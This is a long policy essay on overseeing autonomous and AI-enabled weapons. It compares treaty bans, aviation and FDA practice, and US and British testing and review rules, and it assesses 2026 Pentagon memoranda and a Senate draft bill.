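Lithuania was the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Before parliament voted on the withdrawal in July 2024, the defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which capabilities it would give up (Lex International, *Lithuania’s withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2024). The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2025).

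Lithuania also argued, in the notice that the United Nations (2024) circulated, that better technology, including self-destruct features, had reduced the danger from duds. Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study in response and said that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. The charity has a position to defend, but the M85's makers made similar claims before 2006, so Lithuania would need results from combat to show that its claim is correct.

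The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has lost more members. It goes much further than Amended Protocol II by prohibiting all antipersonnel mines, including those that self-destruct. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five withdrawals had taken effect by 20 February 2026.

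Their reasons concerned regional security and had little to do with how mines behave. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* cited the threat from Russia and Belarus and said that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Lithuania's formal notice, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), also cited a fundamental change in regional security since it joined in 2003. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to a Reuters report relayed by Mail.ru's *СМИ* (2026).

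A state's withdrawal from the treaty banning antipersonnel mines takes effect six months after notice, but not while the state is at war. This rule is meant to hold states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave before one begins. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not permit suspension and that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines.

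Most members have stayed in the treaty. Of its 162 states, 157 report having no stockpile, and members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to the civil war in Myanmar, which never joined, and to civilians returning home in Syria, so the rise is not evidence that the withdrawals were already causing deaths.

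The treaties were much harder to abandon than the American limit. Leaving the mine ban required public notice and a six-month wait, and other governments objected. The Pentagon's limit ended with one signature. Neither the treaties nor the limit required states to show that the hazard had shrunk before relaxing the rule.

### How aviation learns from failures

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, mostly in a few types of aircraft, so even a rare fault tends to show up somewhere. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and alerts the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to the hazards. The FAA can punish violations, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional one if the person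 reports it within ten days.

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legal order to everyone who operates that type. The directive can require an inspection, a new part or a limit on how crews fly, and it is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply. Directives suit machines that share their flaws, because a fault found in one aircraft can lead to restrictions on all aircraft of that design.

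The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of the system. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and begin to correct it within about four seconds.

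The day before, another crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft but landed safely. Their written report left out much of what had happened, and the aircraft went back into service.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. Airlines had to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that was pushing the nose down. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the decades the fleet would be in service. Officials judged that the warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable until the software was ready.

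On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls far enough by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day and the FAA on 13 March. American airlines could not fly it again with passengers until the FAA lifted its order in November 2020.

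The directive took only nine days, so it did well on the third test, but the FAA failed the second. Nobody had shown that ordinary crews could carry out the procedure in time with several alarms sounding at once. That uncertainty was a reason to ground the aircraft, but the FAA treated the pilots as a working safeguard and let it fly. Officials may even have found that decision easier because they had an estimate of 15 crashes to work with instead of an open question about what pilots would do. Boeing employees had also done much of the original certification work on the FAA's behalf, so the regulator was less independent than it looked.

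Despite the 737 MAX crashes, fatal aviation accidents have become far rarer per flight over several decades. Better engines, navigation and training account for some of the improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to reports and directives. The MAX case shows that a regulator can have good evidence, the legal power to act and a habit of using it, and still choose a remedy that is too weak.

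### Changes approved in advance for medical software

Medicine comes closer to the problem of retraining a target recogniser. The maker of a medical device in the United States usually has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from data may need such changes often. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. According to the guidance for artificial intelligence that the agency completed in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

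1. a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
2. a protocol for making and testing them, with the results that a new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

Suppose a program marks suspected strokes on brain scans from two types of scanner. Its plan might let the maker add a third type if the retrained program finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a new set of scans and does no worse than the old version on the first two types. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours as well, needs a new review.

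This does better on the second test than any of the weapons rules. Whatever the agency has not examined stays forbidden, and the maker has to produce evidence before each extension. It also addresses the worry that an update may introduce a worse fault than the one it repairs, because the maker has to agree what counts as passing before seeing the result. How well a plan does on the first test depends on its test data. If the new scans leave out a type of patient, the program can pass and still work badly for those patients.

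The plans help less with the third test. They make it quicker to release an update, but an unchanged program can perform worse when a hospital buys new equipment or begins to treat different patients. The agency depends largely on makers' monitoring and reports of harm to find this out, but a doctor may not know that the software missed something.

The plans are too new for anyone to know whether they make patients safer. Recalls give some indirect evidence about the wider class of devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This could mean that problems went unnoticed before approval, or that makers and hospitals watch new devices more closely. Either way, the first year of use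 produced information that the original review lacked.

### What is missing in war

Aviation and medicine have many uses to learn from. War may too, since an army can launch thousands of drones in a week, but armies often don't find out how those uses turned out. Britain fired more than 100,000 M85 bomblets in Iraq, but King and colleagues could not calculate a reliable failure rate because nobody had recorded the duds systematically. Owners learn even less from drones that send nothing back, like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

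Open reporting is harder still. An airline loses little by telling its competitors about a faulty valve, but an army that publishes the mistakes of its target-recognition software shows the enemy how to cause them. This is a good reason to keep reports from the public, but not from an inspector with a security clearance. Soldiers also have more to fear from reporting than pilots do, because someone who reports a wrong attack may be reporting a crime, and even NASA's confidential reporting scheme gives no protection for crimes or accidents.

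The third missing condition is an independent regulator. The FAA can ground an aircraft that Boeing wants to sell and airlines want to fly, even if it was slow to do so in 2019. A defence ministry usually buys, tests, approves and uses its own weapons. When the Pentagon found its limit on cluster munitions inconvenient, the people who wanted the weapons worked for the same department as those who could change the limit. They were also under a pressure that civil regulators seldom face. Airlines could cancel flights or use other aircraft when the 737 MAX was grounded, but a unit that loses its air defences may have no immediate replacement.

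## How current military rules treat unknown failures

A defence ministry that tests and approves its own weapons still has to follow the rules it wrote for itself. The American rules are unusually detailed and public. The most important is the 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. As written, it partly meets each of the three tests, but it leaves most of the hard decisions to officials.

### What testers have to show

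The US Department of Defense includes unanticipated situations in its definition of failure, so designers have to guard against errors that nobody has listed. Before troops use a weapon, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Testing must be more rigorous when an unintended engagement could do more harm.

The directive specifies no failure rate, confidence level or number of trials, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single number would not suit every weapon. But the directive would allow an official in a hurry to decide that 300 trials without a failure give sufficient confidence to use a weapon in a city, even though the weapon might still fail 1 percent of the time.

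The directive partly passes the first test, which is whether officials must establish how much is unknown. Testers must analyse unanticipated behaviour, but they don't have to report which conditions they never tried or estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. A developer could meet the requirement by analysing only the surprises that testers happened to find.

The directive comes closest to meeting the second test by requiring commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and certification. Under a strict reading, they could not fly a drone over snow if testers had flown it only over desert. But the rule could also be read loosely enough to let them use a weapon in a crowded town when it had been tested only in a mock village.

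The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must break off or ask the operator for further input. This helps protect against a drone that wanders, but the limits depend on what the commander intends, which may be a 24-hour search of a whole district by a weapon tested in 20 trials.

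### Testing again after a change

After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers have to test any further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states", which the US Department of Defense defines as variables or sets of variables reflecting the system's status. A drone's states might be searching, tracking or attacking. Each new state needs extra testing. If engineers change which states can follow which, the whole system may have to go through operational testing again.

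This works well for conventional software. An engineer who lets a drone go from tracking to attacking without an operator's approval has added a new transition, which a tester can see in the design. But retraining a recogniser may change which objects send the drone from searching to attacking without changing any state or transition. The engineers would still have to do "appropriate" testing, but the clearest trigger for a full retest might not apply. This is a serious gap, because retraining can make much of the earlier statistical evidence unusable.

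Before a weapon enters service, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that soldiers discover. That helps with the third test, which is whether new evidence changes the permission in time. However, a fast correction gets little testing, and the directive doesn't require soldiers to stop using the weapon, or to use it over a smaller area, while engineers prepare the correction.

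### Senior review and the ways around it

The US Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before fielding, the officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data and its use. The department counts a prototype as fielded if troops use it in operations, so labeling a weapon experimental does not exempt it from the review.

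A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Those changes are the main ways a distribution shift could arise. How often the rule applies depends on how broadly officials worded the first approval. If they approved attacks on "armoured vehicles in open country", a move into a town would need a new review, but if they approved attacks on "ground vehicles", it might not.

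Some weapons must be tested but are exempt from the senior review. These include autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption is understandable, because a missile may arrive before anybody can approve a shot. But it covers the type of weapon with the best-documented accidents, which includes Patriot in automatic mode.

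The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the duty to test. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver and does not require anyone to do the review later.

### Severity and probability

For the details of safety engineering, the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E, the department's 2012 standard for system safety. Engineers identify a hazard, judge how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is, and look up the risk:

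| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The result determines who has to accept the risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept a medium risk, while a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official.

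The table includes only hazards that someone has identified. The standard also treats any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic, so a weapon that might kill one person is in the same column as a fleet that might make 200 wrong attacks over a city.

The probability is also open to dispute. Engineers may describe it in words if they have no data, so they can call a failure "remote" without running a trial. The rating also depends on whether they consider one drone or the whole fleet. If each of 100,000 single-use drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, the failure is remote for any one drone, but the army should expect ten wrong attacks. The standard's wording for a fleet would put that closer to "occasional", which raises the risk from serious to high.

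### Why the standard grades software differently

For software, the standard states that the chance of a single function failing is hard to determine and cannot be estimated from past data. Engineers therefore grade software by how much control it has over something dangerous and how bad an accident could be.

The most demanding category is for software that controls dangerous equipment with no opportunity for a planned intervention. Software falls into a lower category if an independent safety device has time to step in, and a lower one still if it only informs a person who has other sources of information. A recogniser that directs a drone with no radio link would fall into the most demanding category, so engineers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

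An engineer can establish most of this without knowing how the software will fail, as with Scharre's measure of damage potential. But the analysis was designed for programs that people write. Reviewing a trained recogniser's code can show that the drone runs the network correctly, but not which objects the network will misidentify as propane tanks.

The grading also gives developers a reason to exaggerate what a safeguard can do, because the software can get a lower grade if someone or something might intervene in time. The 737 MAX shows how easily officials can count on an intervention nobody has properly tested.

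If engineers don't finish the work required for the most demanding grade, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high under the standard. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, as it does under very few of the rules for other hazards. But the program can still go ahead if a sufficiently senior official accepts the risk. Like the senior review in the directive, this process sends a poorly understood weapon to a higher-ranking official without limiting what the weapon may do. This step is useful because a senior official can refuse or impose conditions, and has more reputation to lose. But that official decides whether a less well understood weapon gets a smaller operating envelope.

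### The test manual and the British approach

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It extends testing over the life of the system, which suits a learning component better than a single test before delivery. The manual comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to the secretary of defense and is separate from the services that buy the weapons. Under the directive, that office evaluates only the weapons on its own oversight list, which may leave out many small drones.

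Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each main part of the Ministry of Defence appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must manage an AI system's risks throughout its life. The rules do not set an acceptable failure rate or limit a weapon's use according to how much testing it has had.

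British safety engineering also relies on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case can do better on the first test than a table of hazards. If the claim is that a drone is safe over farmland in winter, a reviewer can check which trials support the claim about winter and find that there were only three.

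A safety case can also merely confirm what everybody already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. A ministry that used safety cases for weapons that learn would need a reviewer with a reason to look for gaps.

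### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Lawyers reviewing a weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol binds Britain but not the United States, where the directive separately requires legal reviews, including for modified weapons.

The words "some or all circumstances" let a reviewer find a weapon lawful in some conditions and unlawful in others. For example, a reviewer might conclude that Trumbull's drone, which sometimes attacks school buses, is lawful in open desert but not in a town by day. This finding would set legal limits on where and when the drone can be used, and a cautious lawyer could tighten those limits if the test evidence were weak. The article does not require this caution or specify how much evidence a reviewer needs.

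According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal use, as expected at the time of the review. A failure that nobody expects therefore has no obvious place in the review. It could still matter if the weapon were so unpredictable that its users could not direct it at a specific military target, because the law of war forbids such weapons. Somebody would have to decide which weapons are that unpredictable, as with the Red Cross's proposed prohibition.

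A review can establish only that one version of a weapon is lawful under certain conditions. Under the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews, a weapon that engineers modify after approval needs another review. An army that retrained its target-recognition software every month would need 12 reviews a year. It could reduce the work by having lawyers approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

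A weapon that kept learning during its missions would be harder to approve, because it would change before lawyers could finish examining it. They could approve it only if it would be lawful whatever it learned. That might be possible if a separate device, which the learning could not alter, kept the weapon within a stretch of sea without civilian ships. If the weapon operated over a town, the lawyers would have no basis for concluding that later versions would be lawful.

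Outsiders will rarely find out what the reviewer decides. The Protocol has no inspectors for weapon reviews and does not require states to publish them, and few states are known to carry them out regularly.

### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended much of its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

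The effect on autonomous weapons could be large because the directive has the director's office set standards for collecting data after fielding, and several of the retesting duties apply only "as directed" by that office. If the staff lack the time to direct a retest, it may not happen, and nobody will have broken a rule. The services have their own testers, who may do the work well, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons. Their findings may also never reach the crews, as happened with Patriot.

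In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. The memorandum told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what people intended. It also set up a board that can waive requirements that come from the department's own rules, including the directive on autonomous weapons, rather than from statute.

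The general statement that delay is worse than imperfection may be right for software that drafts reports, where a person can correct the errors. But an error by a weapon out of contact can kill someone before anybody notices it. The statement gives an official no way to tell the two cases apart.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and have it reviewed every year. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

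Several parts of that policy would help with unknown failures if officials took them literally. The memorandum requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Few learning weapons could do that. It also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action. A drone with no antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, probably wouldn't meet that requirement. But the memorandum doesn't specify how much robustness or control is enough, so the department could decide that a commander who cancels the next day's launches has taken corrective action.

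The White House also wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a manufacturer from installing an untested update in a weapon without telling the government. But a manufacturer that discovered a dangerous flaw would also have to persuade the department before withdrawing the software. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

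The yearly review covers the directive, not each weapon, so it could update the rule for new technology but would not show whether a particular recogniser had started to fail. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated in six months. Michael Horowitz, who was assigned to update the directive in 2022 and later ran the aircraft recognition experiments, said the current text was written to adapt to new technologies. He was not especially worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

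Wanting a weapon to be reliable does not help much if nobody has measured its reliability in the new conditions. The military wants reliable weapons because unreliable ones endanger its own soldiers, but the Army wanted the Patriot to be reliable for the same reason.

### Gallego's objections

A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked whether anyone had analysed the effects of shorter testing and looser review, and how the department would protect American troops and civilians in countries that host American bases.

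A government that lets American forces use its territory might withdraw permission if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. Gallego's most original objection is that an enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing them. He asked whether the department had assessed this danger and requested answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he sent the letter.

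The 90-day deadline was for revising a rule, not for testing any weapon, and officials can revise a rule carefully in three months. Whether Gallego's fears were justified depends on what they changed in it.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This is misleading because the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean judgement before launch.

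### Has the new directive appeared?

The deadline was 3 September 2026. There is no known public report of a revised directive from the following three months, and the 2023 version remains the latest publicly known. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without announcing it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials also revised the forces' targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The air traffic experiment suggests that this move would make people slower to deal with failures. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

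If the directive has changed in private too, outsiders cannot assess how it treats unknown failures. Allied forces and airlines, whose aircraft have been hit in earlier accidents, would also find it harder to learn what precautions to expect.

### Counting delay as a risk

The counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how the department now deals with incomplete knowledge. It speeds up the safety and legal reviews, which are among the main checks left on an autonomous gun that protects a base from drones. Because of the exemption for defensive weapons, such a gun would usually not need the directive's senior review.

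According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete their review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must use another service's or agency's existing clearances and test results when commanders face the same threat. If an approving official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

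Reusing evidence can prevent months of pointless repetition when the conditions match, but two bases may face the same drones in very different surroundings. Suppose testers cleared a gun at a desert base, and a base beside a busy civilian airport then wants it. The gun will encounter many more harmless aircraft there. Under the memorandum, the service may not repeat the review until somebody establishes that the move creates a new risk, even though the review would be the best way to find out whether it does.

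Officials who refuse approval must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth told officials, in a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November, to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". None of the provisions made public requires a similar explanation from an official who approves a weapon after very little testing. Anyone who later studied the records would therefore find the possible harm from each delay or denial, but would have to use accidents to reconstruct the harm from hasty approvals.

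The corrected version also now sends legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, and it drops a line about coordinating a review before fielding. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. They may be only administrative, since, according to a footnote, the correction removed references to a particular deputy general counsel.

Under the memorandum, the task force will keep a shared collection of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. This could produce better evidence. If one base found that its gun mistook large birds for drones, others could learn of it quickly, but only if soldiers reported such mistakes and the task force passed on bad news about equipment it is under orders to deliver fast.

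The department says in its release, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or authorise anyone to compromise safety. But deadlines and signatures affect how carefully people apply a rule, even when its wording stays the same.

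### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would put the directive's review process into law. A secretary of defense could then no longer remove the process by memorandum, as the department removed its 1 percent limit on cluster munitions.

Under the draft, weapons would have to let an operator supervise them and intervene or end an attack. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that loses contact at launch. But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

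Each weapon would have to keep records of its target selection data and logic. The dispute over the F/A-18 shootdown shows how useful such records would be. For a weapon with a trained recogniser, they could include the image of what it attacked and the software's confidence score. The records would not explain why the image of a caravan produced that score, but engineers could use them to look for other images that do the same.

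The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would not change anyone's permission to use a weapon unless a rule also specified how many near misses, or what kind, lead to a restriction and who must impose it.

However, another section of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would know how soldiers use the weapons in practice, but they would work for a command whose purpose is to get those weapons into service, while the independent office shrinks.

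None of this was law by early December 2026. In mid-November, the House and Senate still had to agree on a text and pass it, little time was left, and the outcome was uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress for the new command was doubtful.

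If the bill fails, the provisions have a good chance of returning. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Most of the provisions come from a bill that Reed co-wrote.

The Pentagon is setting up its new Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. The project's leaders wrote that, without new legislation, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

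### Adapting to evidence and adapting to urgency

Nearly all these rules let officials change a permission, so they may all look like adaptive oversight. They differ in what prompts the change:

| Provision | What prompts a change | Likely effect on permission |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting under the 2023 directive | new software or surroundings | could narrow or confirm it |
| Waiver under the 2023 directive | urgent military need | widens it |
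| Interim approval of counter-drone weapons | tests that point to low or manageable risk | widens it early |
| Notice to Hegseth's office after 30 days | time passing | adds pressure to widen it |
| Incident repository in the Senate draft | failures and near misses | none unless an official acts |

Urgency can be a good reason to use a poorly understood weapon. Suppose a counter-drone gun has completed 300 trials without firing at the wrong object, but may still do so up to 1 percent of the time. If it encounters 100 friendly aircraft a month and each wrong shot kills three people, it could kill up to three people a month on average. The base should leave the gun off if enemy drones would otherwise kill two people a month, but switch it on if an offensive raises that figure to ten and the gun can stop the drones.

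Nobody has learned anything about the gun in the meantime, so the possible three deaths are as uncertain as before. Only the harm from going without the gun has changed. When the offensive ends, the case for using the gun ends too, unless new trials have lowered the bound. A rule that adapts to urgency therefore needs a way to end the permission, such as having it expire when the attacks stop. The interim approvals in Hegseth's memorandum can have a time limit, which would end the permission if officials let them lapse.

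Officials are usually under pressure to renew an approval. By the time it runs out, soldiers have trained with the gun and commanders depend on it, and a few quiet months may look like proof that it is safe. If the gun met only ten friendly aircraft in those months and fired at none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall only from about 1 percent to about 0.96 percent. If officials had to write down that figure before renewing, they would at least know how little the department had learned.

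## The case for fixed prohibitions and the case for adaptive oversight

Supporters of fixed prohibitions want states to ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons before a war, while no commander depends on them, because officials are under pressure to renew permissions once fighting starts. Supporters of adaptive oversight reply that states still know too little to judge correctly which weapons to ban, and would do better to correct permissions as they learn.

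### What each side wants

The Red Cross and the main campaign group want to ban some autonomous weapons, but not all. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, quotes the Red Cross's 2021 proposal to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because those effects are indiscriminate. The proposal covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it could forbid a drone over a town but leave the same drone lawful over open sea. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, and would restrict the rest.

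Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews. In a March statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' functional understanding of a weapon a key part of meaningful control, and argued that nobody can be held responsible without such control. It is hard to hold a commander responsible for an error that nobody could have predicted.

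The United States prefers existing law and voluntary guidance. Some academics want something in between, with binding or agreed standards that become stricter as a weapon's risk grows.

### Deciding before or after the attack

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes laws by when somebody decides what they require. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers chose the number before anyone drove, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time somebody applies them. Rules therefore tend to be better for situations that come up often and resemble one another.

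Suppose lawyers need 1,000 hours to write a detailed rule that commanders can apply at a glance, while a standard takes 50 hours to write but requires an hour of legal advice for each decision. The rule saves legal time overall after 950 decisions. An army that launches thousands of drones could make that many within a week.

But this assumes that the lawyers can work out a good rule given enough time, and they cannot do so for a failure that nobody has imagined. A standard lets a judge use what people learned later, but by then the attack has happened, and courts rarely examine individual attacks in a war. The American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" has this weakness. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. That reason is sensible, but the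 vague wording leaves the commander to decide what the standard means.

A regulator can set precise limits without making them permanent, because Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the one between fixed prohibitions and adaptive oversight. "No more than 33 flights before the next review" is a rule in his sense, even if each review changes the number. A permanent ban on unpredictable weapons is a standard, because it leaves the meaning of "unpredictable" to be decided later.

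### Harm that nobody can undo

Campaigners often argue that states should be especially careful because deaths are irreversible. This alone does not settle much, since the death of a soldier whom the weapon would have saved is irreversible too. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more useful reason for caution in a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land. They argued that waiting can be worthwhile when a decision is hard to reverse and people will soon know more, even if going ahead looks beneficial on average.

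Imagine that an army is deciding whether to field a weapon for two years. There is a 90 percent chance that the weapon is sound and will save ten lives a year. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw and will cost a net 60 lives a year. On average it saves three lives a year:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

If the army waits, it fields the weapon only in the second year, and only if testing has not revealed a flaw. The best choice depends on what it can learn and whether it can change its mind:

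| Situation | Expected lives saved by fielding now | Expected lives saved by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding is permanent, and a year of tests would reveal the flaw | 6 | 9 |
| The army can withdraw the weapon after a year, and either tests or use would reveal the flaw | 12 | 9 |
| Fielding is permanent, and tests would reveal nothing | 6 | 3 |

In the first row, a simple cost-benefit calculation favours fielding the weapon, but waiting saves three more lives on average. In the second, the army should field it because it can stop after one bad year. The case for adaptive oversight therefore depends on whether someone can actually withdraw the weapon. The third row weakens the case for delaying until more is known, because waiting has no benefit if the tests cannot find the flaw.

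An army can usually recall drones from its depots, but not a design that others have copied. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. The irreversible spread of designs is a better argument for prohibition than the irreversibility of deaths, though a treaty would not remove commercial parts, such as the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, from the market.

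### Promises made before a war

A treaty settles in advance some decisions that officials would otherwise make under wartime pressure. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions did this better than the Pentagon's self-imposed limit, which a single memorandum suspended, but several states have left those treaties because they felt threatened.

The State Department objects that a treaty would restrain only the states that obey it. It told Breaking Defense (2023) that this was not the right time to negotiate one. American officials feared that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of a fast-changing technology, and would not address failures of algorithms used outside automated weapons.

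This objection is strong against a ban on weapons that work well, but weaker against a ban on unpredictable ones, because those also endanger the army that uses them. Still, a desperate army might accept many errors from a cheap drone that destroyed enough tanks, which would put an opponent who had given up such drones at a disadvantage.

### Who could tell that a state had complied?

A ban on weapons that target people looks easier to check than a requirement for sufficient testing. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the list of objects that the drone's software had learned to attack. If they had found "person" on such a list, they would have had strong evidence that the weapon could target people, even without knowing how often it made mistakes.

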